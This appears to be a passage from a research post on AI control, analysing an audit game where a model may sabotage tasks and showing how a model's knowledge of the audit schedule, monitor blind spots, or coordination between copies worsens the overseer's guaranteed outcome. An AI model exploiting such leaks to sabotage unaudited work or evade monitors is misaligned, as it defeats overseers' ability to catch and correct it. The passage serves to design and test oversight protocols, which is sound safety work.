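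Suppose the overseer in the one-task game commits to auditing 60% of tasks. It loses 0.1 if it audits honest work, 0.2 if it audits sabotaged work, and 1 if it misses sabotage. The model gains 1 from successful sabotage and loses 1 if caught.

| What the model knows about the draw | What it does | Overseer's result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Works honestly | −0.06 |
| Everything | Sabotages every unaudited task | −0.46 |
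| The worst possible signal | Sabotages every unaudited task and two thirds of the audited ones | −0.50 |

The worst signal leads the model to sabotage all the unaudited tasks, which are 40% of the total, and an equal number of audited ones. Following the signal gives the model a payoff of 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, the same as honest work, so it has no reason to refuse. The overseer loses from both the missed sabotage and the repairs on the audited tasks. A partly informed model can therefore be worse for the overseer than an all-knowing one, and a designer who checked only the all-knowing case would have missed this. All three figures assume the stated payoffs. A model that sabotages every task regardless would give the overseer a payoff of −0.52.

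This protocol is still useful when we allow for any possible signal. With no audits, the worst result would be −1. For audit rates *a* of at least 1/2, it is −1.1 + *a*, which rises to −0.1 if the overseer audits everything.

A designer can narrow the range by establishing the least that the model knows. *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) orders information structures so that the more information players are known to have, the smaller the set of possible outcomes. *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) illustrates this with a regulator who wants to prevent a run on a bank that is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. In one version, a depositor gains 0.9 by staying with a solvent bank, loses 1 by staying with an insolvent one and gets 0 by running.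 If the depositor has no other information, the regulator can choose what to reveal so that only 10% of insolvent banks suffer a run. If the depositor also has a hint that is right 70% of the time, they have more reason to reject bad advice, and the lowest possible figure rises to 43%, even if the regulator knows the hint.

In the one-task game, a model that is certain to see the draw has only one best response, which gives the overseer −0.46. An overseer who can't keep the draw secret can therefore slightly improve its worst case by publishing it.

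### What a safety claim should state

A claim about a protocol should list its information assumptions in a form that someone else can test.

| What to state | How to check it |
|---|---|
| When the overseer draws its audits, and who can read the draw or the random seed before the model acts | Draw after the work is finished if possible. Otherwise, give testers the model's access and ask them to find the schedule |
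| What the model learns about past audits | Compare everything the model receives after audited and unaudited tasks, including delays and error messages |
| The monitor's error rates on work chosen to evade it | Let testers query the monitor, then pick the sabotage they expect it to miss |
| What different copies of the model share | Run the copies together and look for choices that match too often |
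| Whether the figure is a guarantee or a prediction | Recalculate it for a model that sabotages whatever the consequences |

If 300 independent attempts to find the audit schedule all fail, the success rate of such attempts is below 1%, with 95% confidence. The three-task guarantee is then at least −0.34, as long as the model has no better method and only one try. The overseer should also compare how often the monitor flags the testers' chosen sabotage with how often it flags honest work. If it flags the sabotage less often, following the flags is worse than auditing at random. In the example with the leak, testers who knew as much as the model could bring the monitor's hit rate down from 40% to 6.4%.

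The claim should also specify which items might leak, how likely each leak is, and whether the model can choose where to look. Xu and colleagues distinguish leaks that occur by chance from those where the attacker picks a target to watch, because the best defence can differ. They also show that a key step in the standard way of computing the best defence is NP-hard if any target might leak, so no known method does it quickly in all large cases. When only a few targets can leak, a computer can find the best defence efficiently, so a designer who closes off most possible leaks also makes the remaining guarantee much easier to calculate.
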